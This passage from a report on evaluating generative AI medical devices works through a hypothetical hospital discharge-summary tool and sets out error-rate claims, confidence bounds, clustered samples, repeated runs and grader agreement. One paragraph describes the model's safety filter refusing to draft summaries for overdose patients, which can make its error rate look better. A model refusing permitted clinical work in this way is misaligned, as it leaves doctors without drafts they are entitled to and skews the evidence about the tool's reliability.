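| Clinical proficiency: communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive language, wording that invites overreliance | A true answer that the patient misunderstands |
| Generalizability: robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs, long conversations | An answer that was right only on the run that counted |
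| Generalizability: subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels | A group that does much worse than the average |
| Agentic: conduct during tasks | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; asking a human before irreversible steps | A good result that the device reached by a dangerous route |

A chatbot that advises people whether to seek emergency care shows why the first element needs its own test. Suppose 1,000 people use it and 20 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that tells everyone to stay at home is 98% accurate, but it fails all 20 people with an emergency. One that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but is wrong about the other 980 people. The FDA would count both kinds of mistake as failures, so a manufacturer would have to report them separately and justify the balance between them.

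The discharge tool can over-escalate too. If every draft asks the family doctor for an urgent review, the doctor will soon start to ignore the word "urgent". The calibration element also applies, because clinical notes often conflict. When one entry gives a dose of 5 mg and another 50 mg, the draft should point out the conflict instead of picking a number.

Over-refusal can distort test results. Suppose the model's safety filter stops it from drafting summaries for patients who took an overdose. If the testers drop those patients from the count, the tool's error rate may fall because it avoided some difficult cases. A refusal is less dangerous than a hidden error, since the doctor can see that there is no draft and write one. But the company should still publish the refusal rate beside the error rate and set a separate limit for it.

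Some businesses dislike the comparison with doctors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), evaluation should cover performance, limitations and safety under defined conditions of use, without broad claims of "competency". The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, which have an interest in narrower tests, but it is right on this point. An examiner can assume that a doctor who passes an exam has usually learned a good deal that the exam didn't cover. That assumption is much less safe for a language model. The ten elements therefore work better as a list of questions about one product than as a way to certify general competence.

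### What to compare the output with

A *reference standard* is the answer or expert judgement against which a tester marks an output right or wrong. For much of a discharge summary, the reference standard is the patient's record. If the final prescription says 50 mg and the draft says 5 mg, the draft is wrong. But a tester can't tell from the record which of eleven abnormal results the summary should mention, or how much the family doctor needs to know about a complication that has cleared up.

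The FDA suggests that outputs with no single right answer could be compared with those of either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care or the median clinician in practice (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026).

A panel can say what a good summary of a particular stay should contain. But its members have time to read the notes carefully and discuss them, and a ward doctor at the end of a shift doesn't, so most doctors would also fall short of the panel's standard. A tool's error rate against a panel is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary doctors would do. Consensus can also hide reasonable disagreement. If two of three panellists would mention a resolved complication and the third wouldn't, leaving it out of a draft is hardly an error.

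The median clinician is a more realistic bar, but perhaps too low. A tool that only matches the median could make things worse for patients whose doctors are better than that. The comparison also depends on who those clinicians are. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency might ask whether a device at least matches a "reference clinician" doing the same work, who could be a generalist or a specialist. A kidney specialist might write a better discharge summary for a kidney patient, but where junior doctors write most of the summaries, they are the natural comparison for the discharge tool because they are the ones it would replace.

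The two comparators work best together. A panel can decide what counts as an error, then mark the tool's drafts alongside summaries that ward doctors wrote unaided, without knowing which are which. This gives the company error rates for the tool and the doctors, measured by the same standard.

Wilson Sonsini also reports that the FDA might compare a device with the care a patient would probably get without it, such as a delayed specialist review or no intervention at all. This is sometimes the fairest test. A draft with a small mistake that arrives on the day of discharge may serve a patient better than a perfect summary that arrives three weeks later. But a company could abuse this comparison by choosing a bad alternative, so it should have to show that patients actually face the alternative it names.

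### The two claims

The UK framework for public bodies, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells teams to write down performance targets when they plan a project, including the maximum acceptable error rate. In one of its sample results, a system passes on "functional accuracy" because it met a 90% target. For discharge summaries, that figure would be of little use to a hospital because it doesn't distinguish misspelt ward names from missing allergies.

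Another of the framework's samples is a 98% pass rate on a set of repeated tests, with the other 2% described as "known non-critical issues". That description reassures a reader more than the extra eight percentage points do. The framework also sorts defects by severity in another example, with five critical issues that the team must fix and twelve minor ones.

The company with the discharge tool sets a separate limit for each level of harm that matters:

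- Claim A: fewer than 2% of summaries contain an error that could change care.
- Claim B: fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contain a severe error.

It must show both claims with 95% confidence, meaning that a tool whose true error rate is at or above a test's limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Claim B will need a much larger test than Claim A because severe errors are rare.

Neither claim is enough on its own. If 1.5% of drafts had an error that could change care and all of those errors were severe, the tool would satisfy Claim A but have 15 times as many severe errors as Claim B allows. A tool with no severe errors could satisfy Claim B and still give the wrong follow-up date in one draft out of ten.

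At a hospital that discharges 20,000 such patients a year, a tool exactly at the limits would produce 400 drafts with an error that could change care, including 20 with a severe error. Whether those numbers are tolerable may depend on how many errors the signing doctors would catch and how many they make when they write the summaries themselves.

Both claims cover the drafts before a doctor corrects them. If the company tested only signed summaries, a few very careful doctors could make a poor tool look good, so it needs the error rate of the drafts first. It can then find out in a trial how many of those errors doctors catch. Patients care most about the summary the hospital finally sends, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA may sometimes want to evaluate the human and the AI as a team.

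The AI Act and the draft of Annex 22 both call for criteria to be fixed before testing. The company should fix its definitions of severity at the same time. Suppose the test finds errors that could change care in 2.3% of drafts, which is over the limit. The company could still pass by raising the limit to 2.5%, which would look like cheating, or by deciding that a few of the omitted blood tests were "really minor", which would be much harder for an outsider to notice.

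Claim A could also hold on average but fail for patients over 85. The company should decide beforehand whether the limit applies to each important group or only to all patients together. Applying it to each group protects patients better, but each group then needs enough test cases.

### Who should choose the numbers

No law or regulator sets the 2% or the 1 in 1,000, and there is little precedent to follow. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none was a generative AI device. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. It is a narrow product with a language model that works under a clinician's supervision.

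Common thresholds would let a hospital compare products, which it can't do while each supplier counts different errors. They would also stop suppliers from choosing whatever threshold their product happens to meet.

A regulator can't know every task well. One missing medicine means something different in a discharge summary, which a doctor checks, than in a chatbot's answer to a patient at home. Under the UK framework, testing should be proportionate to the possible impact, and departments can adapt the framework to their own services. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It also warns that if small differences in device classification lead to large differences in FDA requirements, manufacturers may design their products around the classification boundary instead of the risk.

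Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care organisations are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The makers probably are best equipped to measure how often a product fails, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide how many failures patients should accept, since the company gains from each sale and the patient bears most of the harm.

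The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A regulator or standards body could start by defining a severe error for each common task and setting a maximum rate for it. Companies could set the limits for lesser errors, publish them with their reasons, and let hospitals insist on stricter ones. Two discharge tools might then have different versions of Claim A, but a hospital could still compare their results because both companies would be counting the same types of error.

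## How many test cases, and how sure the result is

The company with the discharge tool now has to test its claims that fewer than 2% of drafts contain an error that could change care and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a severe one. Suppose it runs the tool on 1,500 past hospital stays and a panel of clinicians marks the drafts. The panel finds 15 (1%) with an error that could change care and none with a severe error. Both rates are well below the limits, but 1,500 cases are enough to support only the first claim, and whether they do depends on how the company chose them.

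### Choosing the cases

Results from 1,500 stays apply to other patients only if the 1,500 resemble them. Random sampling is the most reliable way to achieve this. The company lists every discharge in the past year that falls within the intended use, and a computer picks stays from the list at random. Stays with missing pages or contradictory notes then have the same chance of selection as tidy ones. Staff picking cases by hand would probably favour the tidy ones, perhaps without noticing.

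*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on cases that were easy to get. Adding more cases chosen in a biased way narrows the range around the estimate but doesn't remove the bias. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), AI responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to be picked as other responses, but the analysis treated the sample as random. The error in the estimate persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

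Random sampling, however, finds few cases from small groups. If 4% of patients have severe kidney disease, a random sample of 1,500 will include about 60 of them. Even if all 60 drafts had no errors, the true error rate in that group could be as high as 5%. The company can fix this by dividing patients into groups, called *strata*, and drawing extra cases from the rare or risky ones, such as patients with kidney disease or on blood thinners. To show an error rate below 2% within one group, it needs at least 149 cases from that group, and more if any of them contains an error.

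The extra cases must not distort the overall result. If kidney patients made up 20% of the test cases but only 4% of discharges, a simple average would count their errors five times too heavily. The company could give each of those cases less weight, but then the usual formula for the bound would no longer apply exactly. It is simpler to keep the random sample of 1,500 for the two main claims and report the extra cases separately.

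Weighting also helps when a company already has test cases that it didn't pick at random. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each class of case will occur in use, then weighting the existing results to match. This can correct for having too many elderly patients in the collection, but not for having no patients on blood thinners or for choosing the easiest elderly patients.

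### Keeping the cases away from the developers

If the developers study the errors in these 1,500 stays and change the prompt to fix them, the company can no longer use those stays to estimate how often the tool fails on new stays. It then needs a fresh sample and should keep it from the developers, as the draft of Annex 22 would require medicine makers to do.

An outside body can hold the cases instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched such a programme in July. Organisations supply datasets that stay hidden from everyone else. NIST tests developers' models on them and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with only three tests and results from one model. A group of hospitals could hold a shared set of discharge cases in the same way, so that each would not have to build its own.

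Using new cases for each test does not stop a company from repeating the test until it passes. A tool whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing any one test. Over ten tests, each on a new sample, its chance of passing at least once could be about 40%. A buyer therefore needs to know how many times the company ran the test.

### The exact bound

In 1% of drafts, the panel found errors that could change care, but a different sample of 1,500 stays might have produced 10 errors or 22. The company needs an *upper confidence bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at a stated level of confidence.

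The upper bound comes from calculating how likely 15 or fewer errors would be at different true error rates. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 1,500 would contain 30 errors on average, and the chance of 15 or fewer would be only about 0.2%, so a true rate of 2% is implausible. The chance rises as the assumed rate falls, reaching 5% at a rate of about 1.54%, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. This is below 2%, so Claim A passes, provided the 1,500 results are independent of each other and the panel marked them correctly.

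Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two who published it in 1934. *Available Guardrails* (2026) sets it out as a pass/fail rule. For x errors in n independent cases, the bound is the rate u that satisfies

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = x

The left side is the probability of x or fewer errors if the true rate is u. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases contain the errors. The system passes if u is no higher than the limit. The bound is *one-sided* because the company only has to show that the error rate is not too high.

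The same observed rate can pass or fail depending on the number of cases. Three errors in 300 drafts is also 1%, but the bound is about 2.6%, so Claim A fails. With 1,500 drafts, the tool could make up to 20 errors and pass, while 21 would put the bound just over 2%.

The company can calculate its chance of passing before it spends any money. With 1,500 cases, the tool has about a 92% chance of passing if its true rate is 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the tool still meets the claim but has only about a one in three chance of passing, so failing the test doesn't prove that a tool is over the limit. A company whose tool is only slightly better than the limit needs many more cases to show it.

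*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models' answers with current Australian clinical policy, had too few questions to establish whether its best model passed. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes both the 95% pass mark and the original 90% mark, which the researchers had raised after seeing earlier results, so the result was undecided under either. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the benchmark would need about 350 questions to show that it fell short of 95%.

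The same paper points out two further problems. The leading model had the highest of 28 uncertain scores, so luck had probably helped it more than the others. The researchers also did not fix a maximum number of questions, and each time someone adds a batch and checks the result, there is another chance to reach a wrong verdict.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

The formula becomes much simpler when there are no errors. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ, so the bound is the rate at which this equals 0.05:

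u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. With no severe errors in 1,500 drafts, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is twice the limit in Claim B. The company therefore hasn't shown whether the tool meets the limit. To show that it does, the company needs about 3,000 drafts with no severe errors.

The table gives the exact numbers of independent cases, all at 95% confidence.

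| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

The last row is the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations in its medical summaries. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would need 15 years to produce 300,000 cases. At 20 minutes per case, a clinician would need 100,000 hours to check them all, which is more than 50 years of full-time work. A company that advertises such a rate either has an enormous test or relies on something other than counting errors in a sample.

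Published safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of test questions, most of them meant to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 questions, which is too few to rule out a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 1,000 even if the model answers every one safely. Kaur argues that these tests are still useful for common problems, since 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. That seems right, and it suggests a simple improvement to safety reports. A developer whose testers saw no harmful answers in 520 attempts could write that the true rate in such a test is probably below 0.57%, instead of reporting only the count.

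Good tools can also fail a plan that allows no errors. A tool with a true severe error rate of 1 in 2,000 is twice as good as Claim B requires, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a severe error. The company might prefer to test about 4,740 cases and allow one. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for a different task, with one test of 299 runs that allows no failures and another of 473 runs that allows one.

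The company has to choose its plan before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 cases, finds one severe error and then adds enough cases to reach the larger total. A tool exactly at the limit would have two ways to pass, and its overall chance of passing would be about 7.6% instead of 5%. Going from 1,500 clean cases to 2,995 doesn't raise that chance, because no result at 1,500 could have passed Claim B.

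Sampling alone is impractical for ruling out extremely rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving by logic that most of a program can't fail and sampling only the rest. Nobody can prove much about a freely written summary, but the discharge company could apply the idea to part of it. A conventional program could compare the medicines in each draft with the final prescription and block any draft that doesn't match. Testers can check such a program thoroughly, and it would remove some of the most dangerous errors without anyone having to count them in a sample.

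### When cases come in clusters

The formulas so far assume that each case is independent, but the 1,500 stays came from ten hospitals, with 150 from each. Cases from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. If a hospital records allergies in an unusual place, the tool may repeatedly miss them there. The tenth such error adds little information about how the tool performs elsewhere.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

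design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how much more alike two cases from the same cluster are than two cases picked at random. It is 0 if hospitals make no difference and 1 if every case in a hospital gives the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

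With m = 150 and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.01 = 2.49. The 1,500 summaries then give about as much information as 602 independent ones, of which 1%, or about 6, would be errors. The upper bound rises from 1.54% to about 1.97%, and Claim A only just passes. At ρ = 0.02, the effective sample falls to about 377 and the bound rises to roughly 2.3%, so Claim A fails.

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 matters when errors are rare. If the average error rate is 1%, it means that the hospitals' error rates have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Some hospitals might have almost no errors while a few have a rate of 3%.

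Kaur notes that the exact bound needs a whole number of independent cases, so applying it to an effective sample size is only an approximation. Kaur recommends statistical models that represent the clusters directly. The margin is 0.03 percentage points, so a different method could easily reverse the result. The company also can't measure ρ well from 15 errors at ten hospitals. A careful buyer would regard Claim A as unproven until there were more data.

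The best way to get more data is to add hospitals. If the 1,500 cases came from 50 hospitals, 30 from each, the bound would be about 1.6% at ρ = 0.01 and 1.7% at ρ = 0.02, so Claim A would pass either way. Adding cases at the same ten hospitals helps much less. With 15,000 cases instead of 1,500, the effective sample at ρ = 0.01 would rise only from 602 to about 940, and it could never exceed 1,000.

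Claim B is harder to support, since 1,000 effective cases can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The correlation for severe errors is probably below 0.01, because a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the hospitals' rates differ by about three times the average. But with any correlation, the 3,000 clean cases in the simple calculation are too few.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how large these effects are in real AI tests. One was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The correlation within templates was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the clusters, contained the true score only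 about half the time.

The correlation was much lower, about 0.037, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random. The discharge company can't learn its own correlation from either figure, but 0.037 is already higher than the level at which Claim A fails.

Qiu also found that results from ten earlier AI systems on SWE-bench could predict this loss of precision quite well for a typical new system. The discharge company could estimate ρ in the same way from previous tests, perhaps of an older version of the tool. But the correlation varied a lot between systems, and Qiu notes that pilot studies in medical trials are usually too small to estimate it precisely.

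The size of the penalty also depends on which hospitals the claim covers. In Qiu's more detailed formula, the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between clusters is multiplied by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of clusters sampled and T is the number that exist. If only these ten hospitals will ever use the tool, t equals T and that part disappears. The company could then claim an average rate for those ten with much more confidence. If it wants to sell the tool to an eleventh hospital, it needs the wider bound.

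### NIST's statistical guidance

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on all questions of a similar kind. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who only wants to rank models on one test, but regulators and buyers nearly always need generalized accuracy.

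NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that one model may clearly outperform another on a benchmark's questions even though the evidence is too weak to show that it would do so on similar questions. A developer could truthfully announce that its model did better on the benchmark, and a buyer could easily take this to mean that it would do better on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI systems on three benchmarks and analysed the results with *generalized linear mixed models*. These models use a system's ability and a question's difficulty to estimate the chance of a correct answer, treating the difficulties as random draws from a wider range. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages. They can also separate variation in difficulty between questions from variation in a system's answers to the same question.

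In one example, the models scored about 83% on average on two tasks, answering questions about simple tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. This is useful to a buyer, who can avoid giving a system the kind of question it always fails but can't avoid failures that are scattered at random.

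Mixed models depend on more assumptions than averages do. A simple mixed model, for instance, assumes that cases are equally alike in every cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that, under that assumption, the model accounts for clustering in the same way as a simpler method that works directly from the data. The simpler method is safer if some hospitals have much more uniform patients than others, and running both is an easy check.

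NIST published other drafts in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March on a voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The agency acknowledged that such tests can't meet every purpose. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own needs. In November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest draft, which is open for comment until 22 February.

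### Repeated runs

The discharge tool may write a different draft each time it processes the same stay, so the company can spend its testing budget either on new stays or on more drafts for the same stays.

For Claim A, new stays are better. If n is the number of stays and r the number of drafts of each, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the measured rate = (variance between stays)/n + (variance between drafts of one stay)/(n × r)

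Extra drafts of the same stay reduce only the second part, while extra stays reduce both. Five drafts for each of 300 stays give less information than one draft for each of 1,500 stays, even though both total 1,500 drafts, because the five drafts for each stay form a cluster.

Reports sometimes confuse the number of prompts with the number of answers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an old model, reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur noticed that the company had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, but hadn't reported how many were harmful. The rate per answer matters most to users because answers are what they receive, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

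Repeats are still useful for understanding the errors. Suppose one tool always fails on the same 1% of patients, while another fails one time in ten on 10% of patients. Both have a 1% error rate. A hospital could catch many of the second tool's errors by generating two drafts and comparing them, but the first tool would make the same mistake in both.

In banking, Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) recommends reporting the range of results and the worst runs as well as the average. The average alone can hide the one report in twenty that omits a company it had to name.

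### How much the set-up changes the answers

Repeated runs test one configuration, but a team setting up an AI tool makes many choices that it could reasonably have made differently. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) of University College London studied how much these choices matter. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics, such as International Affairs. Human coders had already labelled the same questions, and their labels served as the reference standard.

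Yorke compared eight configurations of the model, which differed in whether the prompt included worked examples, asked for reasoning before the answer, or gave the historical period or the questioner's party. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet for 24.3% of the questions, the label changed with the configuration. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the choice of configuration hardly mattered.

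Some of that variation would have occurred even if the set-up had stayed the same. When Yorke ran the main configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. The other configurations disagreed with the main one on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels, so the set-up probably mattered more than chance. But Yorke did the repeats about five months after the original runs, and the supplier could have changed the model in the meantime.

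Agreement between configurations was poor evidence that they were right. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label. The human label may sometimes be the worse one, since a question can fit several topics. For example, when an MP asked for help for a women's refuge that was short of money, the human coders and five configurations filed the question under Law and Crime, while the other three chose Social Welfare. Still, eight versions of one model are likely to make the same errors, so it would be a mistake to count them as eight independent opinions.

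How Yorke counted the results affected measured accuracy more than any change to the prompt did. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the main configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%. No labels had changed, but the disputed questions were harder, so removing them raised the score. It also removed half of the questions about public lands. The discharge company would probably make its own error rate look better in the same way if it dropped every stay on which its panel disagreed.

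Yorke also tried the common rule of sending an output to a person for review when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.99, the rule flagged 41.0% of outputs under one configuration and 0.9% under another. These figures are weaker evidence than the rest because, when the model wrote out its reasoning first, Yorke's method may have measured the model's confidence in a word that came before the final answer. Still, they show that a promise to have people check uncertain outputs means little until someone has measured how many outputs the rule selects and whether those are the outputs with errors.

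The overall distribution of topics was more stable than the individual labels. The same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, though the top two swapped places under three of them. A historian could therefore use any of the configurations to learn roughly what MPs asked about, but a department that divided its budget by the exact shares would get a different result from each.

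In the second half of the study, Yorke read 37 policy documents, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU ones, to see whether they call for checks that would reveal these problems. Both groups call for testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. The UK documents give more of the work to the public body that uses a tool, while the EU documents give substantial testing duties to the provider. Both leave important choices about measures and pass marks to the organisations themselves.

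The AI Act requires consistent performance but doesn't name a statistic for agreement between repeated runs. A guide from several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but doesn't set an acceptable level of disagreement. The provisions that Yorke cites don't specifically cover the effect of dropping disputed cases, so a provider could report the 79.0% without clearly breaking any of them, though broader duties might still rule it out.

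The experiment covers one older model and one task, and choosing from 21 labels is much simpler than writing a summary. Yorke ran 17 configurations, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current products. The document analysis depends on one person's reading, with AI assistance, and covers what the rules say, not what public bodies do. But the main finding, that two configurations can have equal accuracy and still disagree about many individual cases, doesn't depend on the exact figures. The discharge company should therefore choose its configuration before the test and sell that one.

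### Test cases and future patients

A more basic objection to all of these calculations is that test cases are never a true random sample of future use. The company can draw at random only from past discharges. By next year, hospitals may have new medicines and record systems, and doctors may write their notes differently because they know software will read them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the general problem that results can shift when the outputs or the people rating them differ between the test and real use.

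The objection is logically correct. Kaur points out that a perfect test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless one assumes some link between the two. A tool might always fail on a kind of patient absent from the test, and that kind might become common. The link is especially doubtful for public benchmarks. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The makers of the test prompts had designed them to imitate attacks, so a difference from ordinary use was to be expected.

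The objection is a reason to treat the 1.54% bound as a minimum. The bound covers only the uncertainty from chance in which cases were sampled, so the real uncertainty is larger. Random sampling is still better than picking cases by hand, because a hand-picked sample may also fail to represent future cases and may not represent past ones either.

The company can also calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be for the claim to fail. Suppose 10% of future patients are of a kind the test missed, and the bound of 1.54% holds for the other 90%. The overall rate stays below 2% as long as the rate among that 10% is below about 6%. Clinicians would have to judge whether that is plausible, but this is much easier than judging whether future patients will resemble past ones.

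A hospital that thinks its patients are unusual can test the tool on a random sample of its own recent stays. If the tool's error rate there were 6%, a sample of 100 stays would contain about six faulty drafts, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 500. A test that small couldn't prove Claim A, but it would very probably reveal a problem this serious before the hospital started using the tool.

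## Grading open-ended outputs

The bound of 1.54% on the discharge tool's error rate holds only if the panel marked all 1,500 drafts correctly. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but someone has to read a summary against the patient's notes and decide whether anything wrong or missing could change care. Careful clinicians sometimes disagree about this, and a language model used as the grader also makes mistakes. Because Claim A allows errors in fewer than 2% of drafts, a few grading mistakes can reverse the result.

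### From a draft to a mark

A *rubric* is a set of written instructions for turning an output into a mark. According to Hall Render, the FDA contemplates that manufacturers would fix their rubrics before testing, along with the expert *adjudicators*, who decide whether an output is acceptable. For the discharge tool, grading might go like this:

1. A clinician reads the patient's record, before seeing the draft, and lists what the family doctor needs to know.
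2. The clinician then checks the draft under fixed headings (diagnosis, medicines, allergies, pending tests, follow-up) and notes every error.
3. Each error gets a rating of minor, could change care or severe, with the company's written examples as a guide.
4. The draft takes the rating of its worst error.
5. A second clinician repeats all this without seeing the first one's marks, and a third settles any differences.

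The order of the first two steps matters because omissions are easy to overlook in a well-written draft.

A scale with more than three levels of severity can give a false impression of precision. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that the ten points distinguished only three levels of quality.

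The graders should also work blind. If ward doctors' summaries are mixed in with the tool's drafts, the company should give them all the same layout, or the graders will soon learn to recognise the tool's drafts. It should also hide the running total of faulty drafts from the graders. Claim A allows at most 20 faulty drafts in 1,500, and a grader who knows that the count has reached 20 may hesitate to mark another draft as faulty.

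### When graders disagree

Suppose two clinicians each flag 30 of the 1,500 drafts (2%) as containing an error that could change care, and their verdicts match on 98% of drafts. This sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 2% of drafts at random would agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or 96.08%, because both would pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

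κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is so low here because, of the 45 drafts that at least one clinician flagged, both flagged only 15. Each clinician flagged another 15 that the other passed.

The rule for settling disputes can then decide whether the tool passes. If the company counts only the drafts that both clinicians flagged, the tool has 15 errors and passes Claim A. If it counts every draft that either clinician flagged, the tool has 45 errors, or 3%, and fails. If a third clinician settles the disputes, the tool passes only when that person upholds five or fewer of the 30 disputed flags. The company should therefore choose its rule before the test, keep the disputed drafts in the count and publish the number of disputes.

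Written criteria don't guarantee that graders will agree. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) describe how two of them screened research papers for a review. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for the 455 papers they read in full. They kept only 29 of the 455, so their raw agreement may still have been around 90%. They settled disagreements by discussion, which is reasonable among colleagues, but on a hospital panel a senior doctor may talk a junior one out of a correct mark. It is safer to have a third person grade the output without seeing the first two marks.

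Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may go into use. Alpha can handle missing marks, ordered scales and changing graders, unlike the related Cohen's kappa, which is only for two fixed graders who both mark every item. The two clinicians would reach a kappa of about 0.80 if they disagreed on about 12 drafts instead of 30. That is a sensible aim, but kappa tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the graders are just as careful, so a report should also give the counts. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers by hand, so the share in the whole field may differ.

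### Language models as graders

The discharge company could also have an LLM judge grade the draft using the patient's record and the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that mark a single answer. Claim A needs single marks, since the better of two drafts may still be dangerous. According to the paper, though, single marks are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, so the company should keep the judge's version fixed.

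The main attraction of using a language model as the grader is its low cost. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or four cents each. Prices have changed since then, and long hospital records make each judgement more expensive, but human grading still costs far more. At 20 minutes per draft, one clinician would need more than 3,300 hours to grade 10,000 drafts.

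Human grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, found expert grading to be the best method for open-ended tasks. But it notes that a new group of experts would give different scores, and that adding later models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A company can, however, run a fixed judge on every new version of its tool.

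Judges vary greatly in accuracy. In a 2023 study that *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that the much newer GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers only 68.34% of the time. The lower figure doesn't show that judges have got worse, because the answers were different and preferences are partly a matter of taste. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80% in a 2025 benchmark of judges. The discharge company can't tell from these figures how well a judge will grade its drafts, so it has to give the judge and the panel the same random sample and compare their verdicts.

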